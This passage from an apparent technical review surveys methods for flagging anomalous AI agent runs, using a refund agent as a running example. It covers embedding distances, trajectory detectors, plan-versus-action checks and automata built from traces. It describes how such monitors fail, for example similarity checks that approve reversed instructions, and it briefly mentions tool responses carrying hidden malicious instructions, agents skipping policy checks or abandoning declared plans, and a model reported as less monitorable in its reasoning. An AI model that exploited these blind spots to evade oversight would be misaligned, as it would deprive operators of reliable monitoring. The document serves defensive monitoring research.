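The closest thing to a measurement of how wording changes an agent's path comes from robotics. *MobiAgent* (2026) compares two planners, MobiAgent and RoboClaw, both based on GPT-5.4, on four household tasks with three equivalent wordings each. For taking out the trash, RoboClaw divided the job into 6, 12 or 3 subtasks depending on the wording. MobiAgent, which has to choose its subtasks from a fixed catalogue of skills, used 12 each time. Across the four tasks, the gap between the longest and shortest plan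 averaged 3.25 subtasks for RoboClaw and 1.0 for MobiAgent. The sample is tiny, and some of the difference may be ordinary run-to-run variation. Still, the results suggest that a detector should represent plans with a fixed set of step types where possible, since the number of steps in a free-form plan can change with the phrasing.

According to *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), most earlier work on phrasing used single-turn tasks. That paper tests 29 types of paraphrase on agents that act over many turns. An operator can run a simple test of how wording affects tool calls by writing several versions of a typical request and running each one several times. The versions should keep names, numbers and dates unchanged, as the paraphrasing instructions in *AgentRobustBench* (2026) require. If tool calls differ no more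 between versions than between repeated runs of one version, the threshold doesn't need to allow for extra variation from wording.

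## Experiments on prompts: distance between text embeddings

Rewording a request seems to have little effect on which tools an agent calls, so a detector that scores requests should ignore wording. Embeddings are an obvious choice because texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. Scoring requests also lets the detector raise an alarm before the agent acts and before any money moves.

### From a request to a novelty score

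A language model splits a request into tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a vector for each one. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, describe a common next step, which is to average the vectors of all *S* tokens:

*z* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*_*S*) / *S*.

The detector does this for every request in the reference set. It then computes the mean μ of the resulting vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new request is

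*d*²(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

The factor Σ⁻¹ expresses distance in units of normal variation. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, which vary independently with standard deviations of 5 and 1. A request 5 units from the mean along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, while one 5 units away along the second has a distance of 5. In *Trust The Typical* (2026), Mahalanobis distance separated 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones far better than ordinary distance did.

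*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) defines a nearest-neighbour score as the distance from a request to the *k*-th nearest past request, or the average distance to the nearest few. This score works better than Mahalanobis distance when past requests fall into separate groups. Suppose half of a shop's past requests concern refunds and lie near −10 on some scale, and the other half concern deliveries and lie near 10. A new request at 0 resembles neither group, but its Mahalanobis distance is 0 because it lies at the mean, while its nearest-neighbour score is about 10.

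The Mahalanobis distance also needs a large reference set. With 768 coordinates, a common size for an embedding, Σ has 295,296 separate entries to estimate, and with fewer than 769 past requests the estimate has no inverse. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2026) studies chatbots with only five examples of each type of request and proposes shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix with a simpler one.

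Averaging the tokens can discard the very thing that makes a text unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and anomalous texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate them. (Averaging the embeddings of an agent's steps over a whole run carries the same risk.)

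They also tested real text, with BBC news articles as the reference set. The Mahalanobis distance separated Reddit posts and chat dialogues from the BBC articles almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 and 1.00. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.69, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the BBC articles also accepted 92% of these. Their own method, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily, reached 0.97 on the same articles, so the token vectors contained information that distinguished them from the BBC articles.

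### Length as a hidden signal

A high AUROC may come from something as simple as length. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested several novelty scores on short texts such as tweets, text messages and chatbot prompts. The paper uses "trajectory" to mean the path of one input through the layers of a language model, not an agent's series of actions. Its main score, the trajectory radius, summarises this path in nine numbers and takes their Mahalanobis distance from a reference set of normal texts.

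In the spam data, spam messages were on average more than twice as long as normal ones. To remove this difference, Saghir sorted the messages into bins by length and drew equal numbers of spam and normal messages from each bin. One score, which measures how widely a text's token vectors spread and how far they shift between layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 before matching and 0.530 after. On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the score's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

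Length matching did not lower every score. The trajectory radius rose slightly on spam, from 0.828 to 0.848, and more on jailbreaks, from 0.765 to 0.850. Matching left only 30% of the spam data in the trajectory analysis, so the matched result applies only to messages of lengths found in both groups.

For the refund agent, a detector that mostly measures length would flag a customer who describes a broken kettle in five paragraphs and accept a fraudulent request written in one line. If long requests were more often fraudulent, length would be a legitimate signal, but the operator could count words instead of using an embedding.

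### Backward scores

A second problem remained after length matching: the distance score tended to rate hateful tweets as more normal than ordinary ones, with an AUROC of 0.444. The nine numbers behind the score did contain some useful information, because a simple classifier that Saghir trained on them with labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644 on the same new tweets. Results for toxic chatbot prompts were similar, at 0.457 for the distance score and 0.656 for the classifier, although the distance score's result is too uncertain to rule out chance.

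The explanation involves two properties of a group of texts, the position of its centre and its spread. For any group, the average squared distance from the reference mean μ splits exactly into two parts:

average *d*² = (*ν* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*ν* − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹*C*).

The first part is the squared distance from μ to the group's own centre *ν*. The second is the group's spread around *ν*, where *C* is the group's covariance matrix and tr sums its diagonal entries.

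Suppose normal requests are centred on the reference mean with a spread of 9, so their average squared distance from it is 0 + 9 = 9. Anomalous requests are centred 2 units away, which contributes 4, and have a spread of 2, so their average is 4 + 2 = 6. The anomalous requests are closer on average even though their centre is farther away. If both groups follow bell curves along a single coordinate, the AUROC is about 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This could happen at a shop where honest customers phrase their requests in many different ways and a fraud ring uses one template.

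Saghir measured this pattern on the hate-speech tweets. The hateful tweets' centre was farther from the reference mean than the ordinary tweets' centre, which added 0.38 to their average squared distance, but their smaller spread subtracted 2.08. To test the role of spread, he moved the hateful tweets' vectors outwards from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. The AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545, though the uncertainty around the new value still includes chance. On spam, where the anomalous group was more scattered, equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. An operator can't use this as a fix, because it requires knowing which texts are anomalous.

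Reversing the score, so that low distances count as suspicious, has the same drawback. It raises an AUROC of 0.444 to 0.556 but would ruin spam detection, and an operator without labelled bad runs cannot tell which direction is right.

Distance worked much better when the anomalous texts were about a different subject. The table shows the same paper's results, all with matched lengths, for a nearest-neighbour score on averaged embeddings and for the trajectory radius.

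| Normal texts | Anomalous texts | Nearest neighbours | Trajectory radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World news | Sports news | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Five types of voice-assistant command | Two other types | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 50 types of question to a bank | 27 other types | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary tweets | Hate speech | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Non-toxic chatbot prompts | Toxic prompts | 0.30 | 0.46 |

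Neither score did much better than guessing on the bank questions, which are the closest to the refund agent's situation because they all come from customers of one business. The toxic prompts had the worst nearest-neighbour result, whereas *Trust The Typical* reports that toxic text lies far from safe text. So whether harmful text looks unusual probably depends on the embedding and the reference texts.

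These figures come from a small language model (0.6 billion parameters), and a dedicated embedding model might do better. Across ten further datasets, the trajectory radius was clearly better than chance on five, and the results on the other five were inconclusive. But the rankings were backward again in a later test on ironic tweets, with the method fixed in advance, where the trajectory radius scored 0.435 and a nearest-neighbour version scored 0.415.

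Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, fails on different kinds of prompts. On Saghir's development data, it did better than chance on toxic prompts (0.591) but well below chance on spam (0.298). *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) applies perplexity and Mahalanobis distance to entire conversations, including the model's replies.

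### Numbers

A request to refund 40 dollars and one to refund 4,000 dollars have the same subject and nearly the same words. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether embeddings preserve such differences in numbers. It uses 1,000 financial questions written for the test, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An embedding model passes if the question's vector is closer to the correct answer's vector than to the incorrect answer's.

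Thirteen widely used models averaged 54% accuracy across 18 ways of writing the numbers, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller, older types averaged 51%. Accuracy was 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers such as 40 and 50.0% for four-digit ones such as 4000. The best single result was 74.2%, for numbers like 0.8.

The surrounding text seems to be part of the cause. The researchers put every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholder and compared the vectors for neighbouring numbers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarities were all close to 1 when the numbers were in the sentence, and varied more when the numbers stood alone. Most models also did better on the questions after the researchers removed the financial context.

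This test is harder in one respect than novelty detection, because the embedding must reflect that 20 is over 15 and 5 is not, while a detector only needs the embedding of a 4,000-dollar request to be unusual. A hundredfold difference may also be easier to detect than the difference between 220 and 180. The results give little reason to rely on a detector to catch a 4,000-dollar request, though they don't prove that it would miss one. An operator can check by changing only the amount in real requests and comparing the change in score with the ordinary differences between customers. If the amount matters, a rule that reads the number directly is simpler and more reliable.

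### Negation

Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a request while barely changing its embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may not be available". Their embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) measured this on a larger scale. Cao took pairs of sentences whose similarity people had rated, added a negated copy of the first sentence, and checked whether the first sentence's vector lay closer to the negated copy or to the other sentence. For the pairs rated most similar, the other sentence was closer in 77% of cases on average. For pairs rated slightly lower, the negated copy was closer in 52% of cases. *Reproducing NevIR* (2025) found a related weakness in retrieval systems, where most of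 the models tested still failed to account for negation, although newer ones did better.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits deployed software that compares an agent's instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. The software flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. One of them changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, and scored 0.96. All 56 scored above 0.83, as did the 15 faithful rewrites, so moving the threshold would hardly have helped. Changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should" were among the hardest changes to detect, and the check did worse on both than on negation.

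Frias argues that cosine similarity mainly measures how much of the wording changed. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In his data, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their words with the original, and faithful restatements shared about 6%. A similarity check will therefore tend to approve the reversal and question the restatement, when a monitor should do the opposite.

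The embeddings were better than this suggests. When Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best embedding models separated them with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, while the model in the audited software was at chance. A better model alone wasn't enough, because real rewrites vary in how many words they share with the original. Correcting the score for word overlap raised accuracy to 75% on the texts used to fit the correction, but accuracy was only 53% on texts from a separate writing session. Each combination of meaning and overlap had only ten pairs, and one person labelled them all.

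Frias compared pairs of texts, while a novelty detector compares a request with a whole reference set. A nearest-neighbour score still depends on the similarity between pairs. If past customers often wrote "please refund my order", the embedding of a new request that says "please do not refund my order" will probably be close to theirs, so the request will get a low novelty score.

### GEM: unfamiliar inputs to screen-operating agents

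The most favourable results come from agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at the screen. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed *GEM* to help such an agent recognise inputs outside its training, such as an unknown app. At each step, the agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot. GEM takes an embedding of both from one of the agent's layers and measures its distance from the average embedding of the training data.

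Wu and colleagues noticed that the distances of normal inputs form several clusters, so GEM does not assume that a larger distance is more suspicious. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell curves, to the distances and choose the number of curves with a standard statistical criterion. GEM accepts an input if its distance lies within three standard deviations of the centre of any curve. Suppose normal distances form clusters around 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. GEM accepts distances from 7 to 13 and from 17 to 23. It flags an input at 15, which a detector with a single upper limit would accept.

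This would help with some of Saghir's backward cases, where a compact anomalous group lies closer to the mean than normal texts do, but only if the group falls into a gap between the accepted ranges. GEM also reduces each embedding to one number, so two inputs on opposite sides of the average look the same if they are equally far from it.

The researchers trained an agent on tasks from more than 70 Android apps, then tested GEM on that dataset's test split and on eight other datasets, which they treated as unfamiliar. GEM's accuracy was 100% on five of the eight and 89.5% on the worst, a set of desktop-computer tasks. On average, its accuracy was 23.7% better than that of the best older method. One older method, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, also accepted 32% to 49% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the type of device.

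The perfect scores may partly reflect an easy test. Desktop screens look very different from phone screens, and even two sets of phone screenshots may differ in size or style. An unfamiliar request in a familiar app would be harder to recognise. The results also depended heavily on the underlying model. With OS-Atlas, accuracy on the smartphone datasets was only 33%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model having already been trained on most of them.

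They also used the detector, GEM, to decide when to pass an input to a stronger model, GPT-4o. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the agent alone chose the right action in 49.38% of steps. This rose to 58.78% when inputs that GEM flagged as unfamiliar went to GPT-4o. They did not compare this with passing on the same number of inputs at random, so some of the gain may simply come from using GPT-4o more often. Checking an input took 0.05 seconds, which is fast enough to do at every step.

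Wu and colleagues observed that, within the familiar data, the agent tended to succeed more often on inputs far from the average than on those close to it. Simpler detectors that use distance from the average to predict failure could therefore be wrong about these inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that distant inputs are harder to confuse with others, so the model learns them more distinctly.

### What the request leaves out

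A score for the request can show that a customer is asking for something new, particularly if the subject is new. The operator can then hand the request to a stronger model or a person before the agent acts. The score can't show what the agent does next, so all five variants of the refund run, which answer the same familiar request, get the same score. Something after the request may also cause a deviation, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's response. GEM's repeated checks would detect an unfamiliar screen, but not a wrong tap on a familiar one. Embedding the tool arguments would at least include the payee and the amount in the score, though it would have the same weakness with numbers.

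Request embeddings can also help a detector choose which past runs to compare a new run with. Refunds are common for the shop's agent, so a call to `issue_refund` looks normal against the full reference set, even if the customer only asked when a parcel would arrive. If the detector instead compares that run with the 50 past runs whose requests were most similar, few or none of them will contain a refund, and the call will stand out.

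## Experiments on plans and whole trajectories read as text

Scoring extends naturally from the request to the rest of the record by also embedding the agent's plan, its calls and the responses it gets. The designer then has to decide how to turn a run of many steps into something a detector can score.

### What averaging does to one bad step

The simplest method is to embed each step and average the vectors. If a run has *n* steps and one of them moves by δ while the others stay the same, the mean moves by only δ/*n*:

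(*z*₁ + … + (*z*ₖ + δ) + … + *z*ₙ) / *n* = mean + δ/*n*.

In the four-step refund run, a quarter of the change remains. In a run of 40 steps, a fortieth remains.

Averaging also cancels some of the harmless variation, so the loss is smaller than δ/*n* suggests. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, and normal steps vary along it independently with standard deviation σ. The mean of *n* steps then has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*, and the bad step shifts the mean by δ/(σ√*n*) times that standard deviation. The table gives the recall of two detectors for a bad step with δ = 4σ, at a false-positive rate of 5%. One detector scores the average, and the other scores every step and keeps the highest score.

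| Steps in the run | Recall, average | Recall, highest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 64% | 96% |
| 40 | 16% | 85% |

The average does even worse if runs also differ in subject. A run about a kettle and a run about a coat differ a little at every step, and these differences don't cancel out.

Averaging also discards order, so it cannot separate two runs that contain the same steps in a different sequence, as Okabe et al. (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*. For the refund agent, paying before the policy check and paying after it give the same average as long as the text of each step is the same. To preserve order, Okabe et al. also tested a version that keeps a sequence of 768-number vectors, one per step.

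### Trajectory Guard

The effect on agent plans was severe in *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026). The trajectories were lists of steps, either short commands such as "Check roaming charges" or structured tool calls. Advani averaged the step embeddings and fitted three standard one-class detectors to normal trajectories. Their F1 scores on the test set were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. The test set had 1,000 normal and 836 anomalous trajectories, so flagging everything would have scored 0.63, higher than two of the three detectors. The best detector still missed 43% of the anomalies.

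Trajectory Guard keeps the steps separate. A recurrent network reads the step vectors one at a time and compresses the sequence into 128 numbers. Another network converts the embedding of the task into 128 numbers as well. Advani trained both on 5,752 normal trajectories to minimise

loss = *L*_match + 0.5 × *L*_rebuild.

The matching term compares the distance from a task to its own trajectory with the distance from that task to a trajectory for some other task:

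*L*_match = max(0, *d*(task, own) − *d*(task, other) + 1).

The matching term is zero when the other trajectory is at least one unit farther away than the right one. If the right trajectory is at distance 0.4 and the other is at 0.9, the term is 0.5. The rebuilding term is the squared error between the original step vectors and a decoder's reconstruction of them from the 128 numbers. A poor match suggests a plan for the wrong task, and a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar sequence of steps.

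Advani then trained versions with only one of the two terms and compared them on a validation set.

| Training | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Task match only | 0.82 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.92 |

Task match contributed more than reconstruction, which makes sense because many of these anomalies were reasonable steps from some other task. The scores may be slightly optimistic, because Advani chose the alarm threshold on the same validation set. Choosing the threshold also required examples of bad runs, even though training did not.

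The full model reached 0.92 on the test set as well. Its precision and recall there imply it flagged about 5% of normal trajectories. An operator with one bad run in a thousand would therefore review about 50 normal runs for each bad one, which is a lot if each review takes several minutes.

F1 still fell from 0.96 for trajectories of 2 to 5 steps to 0.87 for those of 11 or more. Advani attributes the drop to representing every trajectory with 128 numbers, however long it is. Long normal runs then reconstruct badly and cause false alarms. Dilution therefore remains, though it is milder than with an average.

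A larger concern is that GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting one to three unsuitable steps into normal trajectories. In one example, it added "Search for new applications to download" and a check for tower maintenance to a customer's telecom task. Both examples that Advani prints are two steps longer than the originals, so the detector may have relied on length. GPT-5's instructions were to add steps and not to remove any, so the results provide little evidence about how the detector would handle variant 4 of the refund run, where the agent skips the policy check.

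Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity and adds two external test sets. Recall was 0.86 on 3,802 trajectories from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 0.92 on 184 failure logs from Who&When, a collection of runs by groups of agents. Neither set contained normal runs, so the false-positive rate could not be measured, and a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. The agents in these sets were not in the training data, so a novelty detector might well flag their normal runs too.

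Language models that judged the same plans directly were competitive. Gemini Flash 1.5 reached an F1 of 0.95 on the synthetic test set without any training on it, but took 603 milliseconds per plan, compared with 32 milliseconds for Trajectory Guard.

### Finding the faulty step

Keeping the steps separate also shows a reviewer where to look. In *TripletAD*, Wadhwa and Nath (2026) embedded each step with the same small model that Advani used and scored it on its own. They trained their supervised detector on runs in which the faulty step was labelled. On 363 test traces, each with one deliberately inserted error, the highest-scoring step was the faulty one 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for a random choice.

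On simulated household tasks, which took 30 steps on average, the detector found the faulty step in 79.6% of traces, while guessing would find it in 3.3%. Averaging over 30 steps would have reduced that step's deviation to a thirtieth of its size. But every test trace contained an error, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the detector would flag a normal run. An operator without labelled failures would also have to score each step by plain distance, which can rank runs backward, as Saghir found with short texts.

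A language model can also read the whole trace as text, without first embedding it. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read the instruction and every thought, action and observation, then output a verdict and the number of the first faulty step.

Training it required many bad runs with known errors. Liu and colleagues took successful runs from an existing collection, altered one step, usually near the middle, and had a strong language model write the rest of the run. For the refund agent, this could mean changing the policy check to look up the wrong product, then generating the refund that follows from the wrong answer. If the original later steps had been kept, they would have contradicted the altered one and made the error too easy to spot. The resulting dataset has 31,742 bad runs, each paired with its original. When people reviewed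 500 samples, they agreed with the labelled error type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled step in 94.5%.

The errors fall into three groups of roughly equal size:

- Task failures come from faulty reasoning, a wrong tool or invalid arguments.
- Inefficiencies are loops and detours that leave the outcome unchanged.
- Unwarranted continuations are runs in which the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

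Most of the inefficiencies would count as superficial variation here. In variant 5 of the refund run, the agent opens a help page it doesn't need, and TrajAD learns to report detours like this. A shop that cares about wrong payments would have to relabel them as normal before training.

TrajAD reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and bad runs) of 81.81%. The same model without fine-tuning scored 70.43%, and a model twice as large scored 67.90%. TrajAD misjudged about 17% of a test set that was half normal and half bad runs, so most of its alarms would be false where bad runs are rare.

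The difference was much larger for locating the error. Liu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right step number and a description that roughly matched the faulty content. They added the second condition because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often by guessing. On this joint measure, TrajAD scored 53.75% and the best untrained model scored 9.07%.

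Training and test runs came from the same 13 kinds of task, so Liu and colleagues also trained a version without household or other physical tasks and tested it on those excluded tasks.

| Training | Detection F1 | Joint localisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70.89% | 11.48% |
| Four other domains | 83.09% | 38.25% |
| All domains, including the tested one | 83.84% | 52.54% |

Detection transferred almost completely, but localisation transferred only in part. The same procedure produced the errors in all five domains, so the model may have learned to recognise signs of that procedure as well as real faults. Small differences in these scores also mean little, because TrajAD's F1 fell from 85.31% with 50,000 training samples to 81.81% with the full set of about 60,000.

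### Leaving out the reasoning text

In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tested whether embeddings could predict if a run would succeed. They embedded only the agent's actions and their results, leaving out the agent's thoughts, which TrajAD includes. Three models attempted each task 50 times on τ²-Bench (customer service), BFCLv3 (function calling) and AgentClinic (medical diagnosis). The study kept only tasks on which a model had both successful and failed runs.

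For each task, they fitted simple classifiers to about 33 labelled runs and tested them on the remaining runs. They also trained their own model, Precog-RM, on other tasks from the same benchmark to compare a new run with labelled successes and failures of the same task. The table gives the AUROC for separating successful from failed runs, as a range over the three models.

| Benchmark | Classifier on averaged embeddings | Precog-RM |
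| --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 0.891–0.928 | 0.925–0.950 |
| BFCLv3 | 0.830–0.927 | 0.873–0.923 |
| AgentClinic | 0.772–0.849 | 0.777–0.865 |

Averaged embeddings did well here, which seems to contradict Advani's result. The likely explanation is that the classifiers had an easier problem. All runs in a comparison had the same task, so differences in subject could not obscure the difference between success and failure, and the classifiers could learn from the labels which direction in the embedding separated the two. A failed run may also differ from a successful one at many steps, in which case averaging would dilute the difference less. The averages therefore retained useful information, but a one-class detector on a mixture of tasks may not find it.

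The evidence for dropping the reasoning text, given in an appendix, covers 37 customer-service tasks and one model, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, because the other two models don't expose their reasoning. Gill and colleagues compared averaged embeddings with a method that groups similar steps and represents the run as a sequence of group labels.

| Text included | AUROC, averaged | AUROC, grouped steps |
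| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions and observations | 0.910 | 0.916 |
| Reasoning only | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| All three | 0.906 | 0.852 |

Reasoning alone predicted the outcome fairly well, but adding it to the actions and observations did not improve the predictions. When steps were grouped, adding it made the predictions worse, presumably because differences in wording separated steps that belonged together. Including the reasoning may hurt a one-class detector more, since it has no labels to learn from.

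However, predicting success is a narrower aim than detecting deviations. An agent could complete a task and still explain in its reasoning that it had skipped a check to save time. The actions would show the missing check but not the motive, which a reviewer would want to know. Reasoning text may become less informative over time, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

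Precog-RM also needs labelled runs from the domain where it will be used. When Gill and colleagues trained it only on the other two benchmarks, its AUROC on τ²-Bench was 0.816, slightly below the 0.829 of the same network with random weights. It transferred better to unseen models. In AgentClinic, some outcomes were still undecided when the trace ended, so no representation of the trace could predict them. When each model repeated its final diagnosis ten times from the same record, it gave a real mixture of right and wrong answers for 17% to 34% of the runs.

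### Stated plans and the actions that follow

A plan can be scored before the agent does anything, and because it is short, one odd step stands out more. But a plan only describes what the agent intends, or at least what it says it intends. The refund agent can write "look up the order, check the policy, issue the refund, email the customer" and then skip the policy check. Its plan would have the same embedding as in a normal run.

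In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents depart from their plans. Three models wrote a plan for each task and then chose their actions one at a time, with the plan in view. A run passed if a program found the planned steps in the planned order, even with other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs passed, depending on the model and benchmark. Runs with longer plans passed less often. On the household tasks, 37% to 50% of runs with plans of four or five steps passed, compared with 5% to 21% of those with six or seven steps.

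These percentages are rough, because it is hard to judge whether an action fulfils a planned step. Two people who checked 100 of the household runs agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with them about as well, at 0.31 and 0.34. An operator comparing plans with actions will have the same difficulty, unless the agent has to write its plans as a list of tool names.

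A good plan also doesn't imply a good run. Oota and colleagues had a language model rate the plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3. The correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was never stronger than 0.18. When DeepSeek-V4 chose its actions freely, its plans averaged 2.84 and it completed 48% of the tasks. When it tried several plans and kept the best run, its plans averaged 2.53 but it completed over 90%.

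Differences between an agent's plan and its actions would not work as a general alarm, because they are too common and often harmless. Qwen3.6-35B kept to its plan in 24% of the household runs and succeeded in 54%, so at least 30% of its runs succeeded despite a departure from the plan. Sometimes an agent ought to abandon its plan, for example when it learns from a tool's response that the order has already been refunded.

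Plans are more reliable when software enforces them. Oota and colleagues also built versions in which a program gave the agent one planned step at a time, which guaranteed the correct order. But agents with a fixed plan still completed every step within the allowed number of actions in only 54% to 73% of the household tasks, so the trace is still needed to establish which steps took place.

For an agent that chooses its own actions, comparing the plan with the trace works best when limited to the steps that matter. Some monitoring platforms already compare planned with executed tools, and the refund shop could use such a comparison to look only for planned policy checks that the agent skipped and payments that were not in the plan. This would miss the new account in variant 3 if the plan says only "issue the refund", because the payee appears in the arguments of the call.

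## Experiments on tool names and their order

On the five invented refund runs, scoring pairs of neighbouring tool names ranked a harmless reordering as more novel than a skipped check and missed the wrong payee. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of representation on twelve public datasets, most with hundreds or thousands of agent runs. They turned the traces into automata, which are sets of states linked by labelled transitions. Software replays a trace by following one transition per step.

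### Building the automaton

The software gives each message in a trace a short label called an activity. If the message contains a tool call, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise the software looks for an action tag or a command. If it finds neither, it uses the sender's role and the type of content, such as "user: text". Each dataset has between 6 and 42 activities.

Suppose the refund agent's reference set has 100 runs. In 90 of them, the agent looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund and sends the email (L, C, R, E). In nine, it also opens a help page after the lookup (L, F, C, R, E), and in one it skips the policy check (L, R, E). The software arranges these runs in a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a run, giving eleven states including the start.

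The software then merges all states that the agent reached by the same activity. The C after L and the C after F become one state, for example. This leaves six states, one for each activity plus the start:

| State | Next activity (number of times) |
| --- | --- |
| Start | L (100) |
| L | C (90), F (9), R (1) |
| F | C (9) |
| C | R (99) |
| R | E (100) |
| E | none |

Finally, the software deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state. Here it deletes the step from L to R, which only one run took, so skipping the check doesn't count as normal. If two of the 100 runs had skipped the check, the transition would have stayed. The filter doesn't depend on whether a step is harmful, so it would also have deleted the harmless step from L to F if only one run had opened the help page.

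The resulting automaton is a table of directly-follows pairs in another form, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge, so it has the limits described in the formal analysis. Fitness in this study is the share of a trace's steps for which the automaton has a transition. Every state also counts as a valid end, so a run that stops after the refund fits perfectly.

### Learning from observed runs alone

Cho and colleagues don't claim to recover the full set of runs an agent could produce, because a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold rules out a general method for doing so. Gold studied a learner that receives strings from an unknown language one at a time. The University of Cambridge's *Formal vs Natural part3* explains that the learner gets only positive evidence, meaning it never sees a string marked as wrong. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, even the class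 of regular languages, which are those that finite automata describe, is not learnable under these conditions.

Suppose the refund agent's past runs contain one, two or three order lookups. Any number of lookups may be normal, or a fourth may be a fault. If the learner accepts any number and the true limit is three, no normal run will ever reveal the error. If it sets the limit at the largest number seen so far and there is no true limit, it will have to keep raising the limit.

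Any method that learns only from observed runs therefore needs a rule for how far to generalise. The table compares four methods on SWE-agent, a dataset of 2,000 runs by a coding agent.

| Method | States | Fitness on held-out runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RPNI | 59,510 | 0.646 |
| Alergia | 35 | 0.999 |
| Merging by last activity | 25 | 0.999 |
| EDSM | 1 | 1.000 |

RPNI and EDSM are older algorithms that need examples of wrong strings to decide which states to merge. Without such examples, RPNI merged few states before its two-minute limit, and its automaton fitted new runs poorly. EDSM merged everything into one state, which accepts any sequence. Alergia merges states whose continuations are statistically similar.

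Cho and colleagues also calculate how many runs are enough to see every normal transition. If a transition occurs in at least a share *p* of traces, the chance that *N* independent traces all lack it is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is at most *e*^(−*Np*). With *r* transitions, the chance that at least one is missing is at most *r* times that. To keep this chance below δ, the operator needs

*N* ≥ (1/*p*) ln(*r*/δ).

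For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 traces. The result depends mainly on how rare a transition the operator wants to include, and it rises to about 6,930 traces with *p* = 0.001.

The formula slightly underestimates how many traces this algorithm needs because it treats a transition as learned after one occurrence, while the filter usually deletes transitions that occur only once. If no trace contains a given transition more than once, seeing all 51 transitions at least twice takes about 920 traces. Real traces also aren't independent, and Cho and colleagues estimate that this raises the number needed by about 11% on average.

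Average fitness barely reflects missing rare transitions. On SWE-agent, it reached 0.99 after 240 training traces, but rare commands kept adding states until about 1,200 traces. A detector deployed after 240 traces would have treated those commands as new.

### The surprise score

Fitness treats a transition that the agent took twice the same as one that it took a thousand times. To use the frequencies, Cho and colleagues estimate the probability of activity *a* in state *q* as

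*P*(*a* | *q*) = (times *a* followed *q* + 1) / (times any activity followed *q* + number of activities).

Adding one to each count, called add-one smoothing, prevents unseen steps from having a probability of zero. The surprise of a run of *T* steps is the average negative log probability:

surprise = −(1/*T*) Σ log₂ *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*ₜ).

Suppose there are 10 activities and the reference set contains 100 visits to a state. An activity that followed the state 89 times has probability 90/110 and a surprise of 0.3 bits. One that never followed it has probability 1/110 and a surprise of about 6.8 bits.

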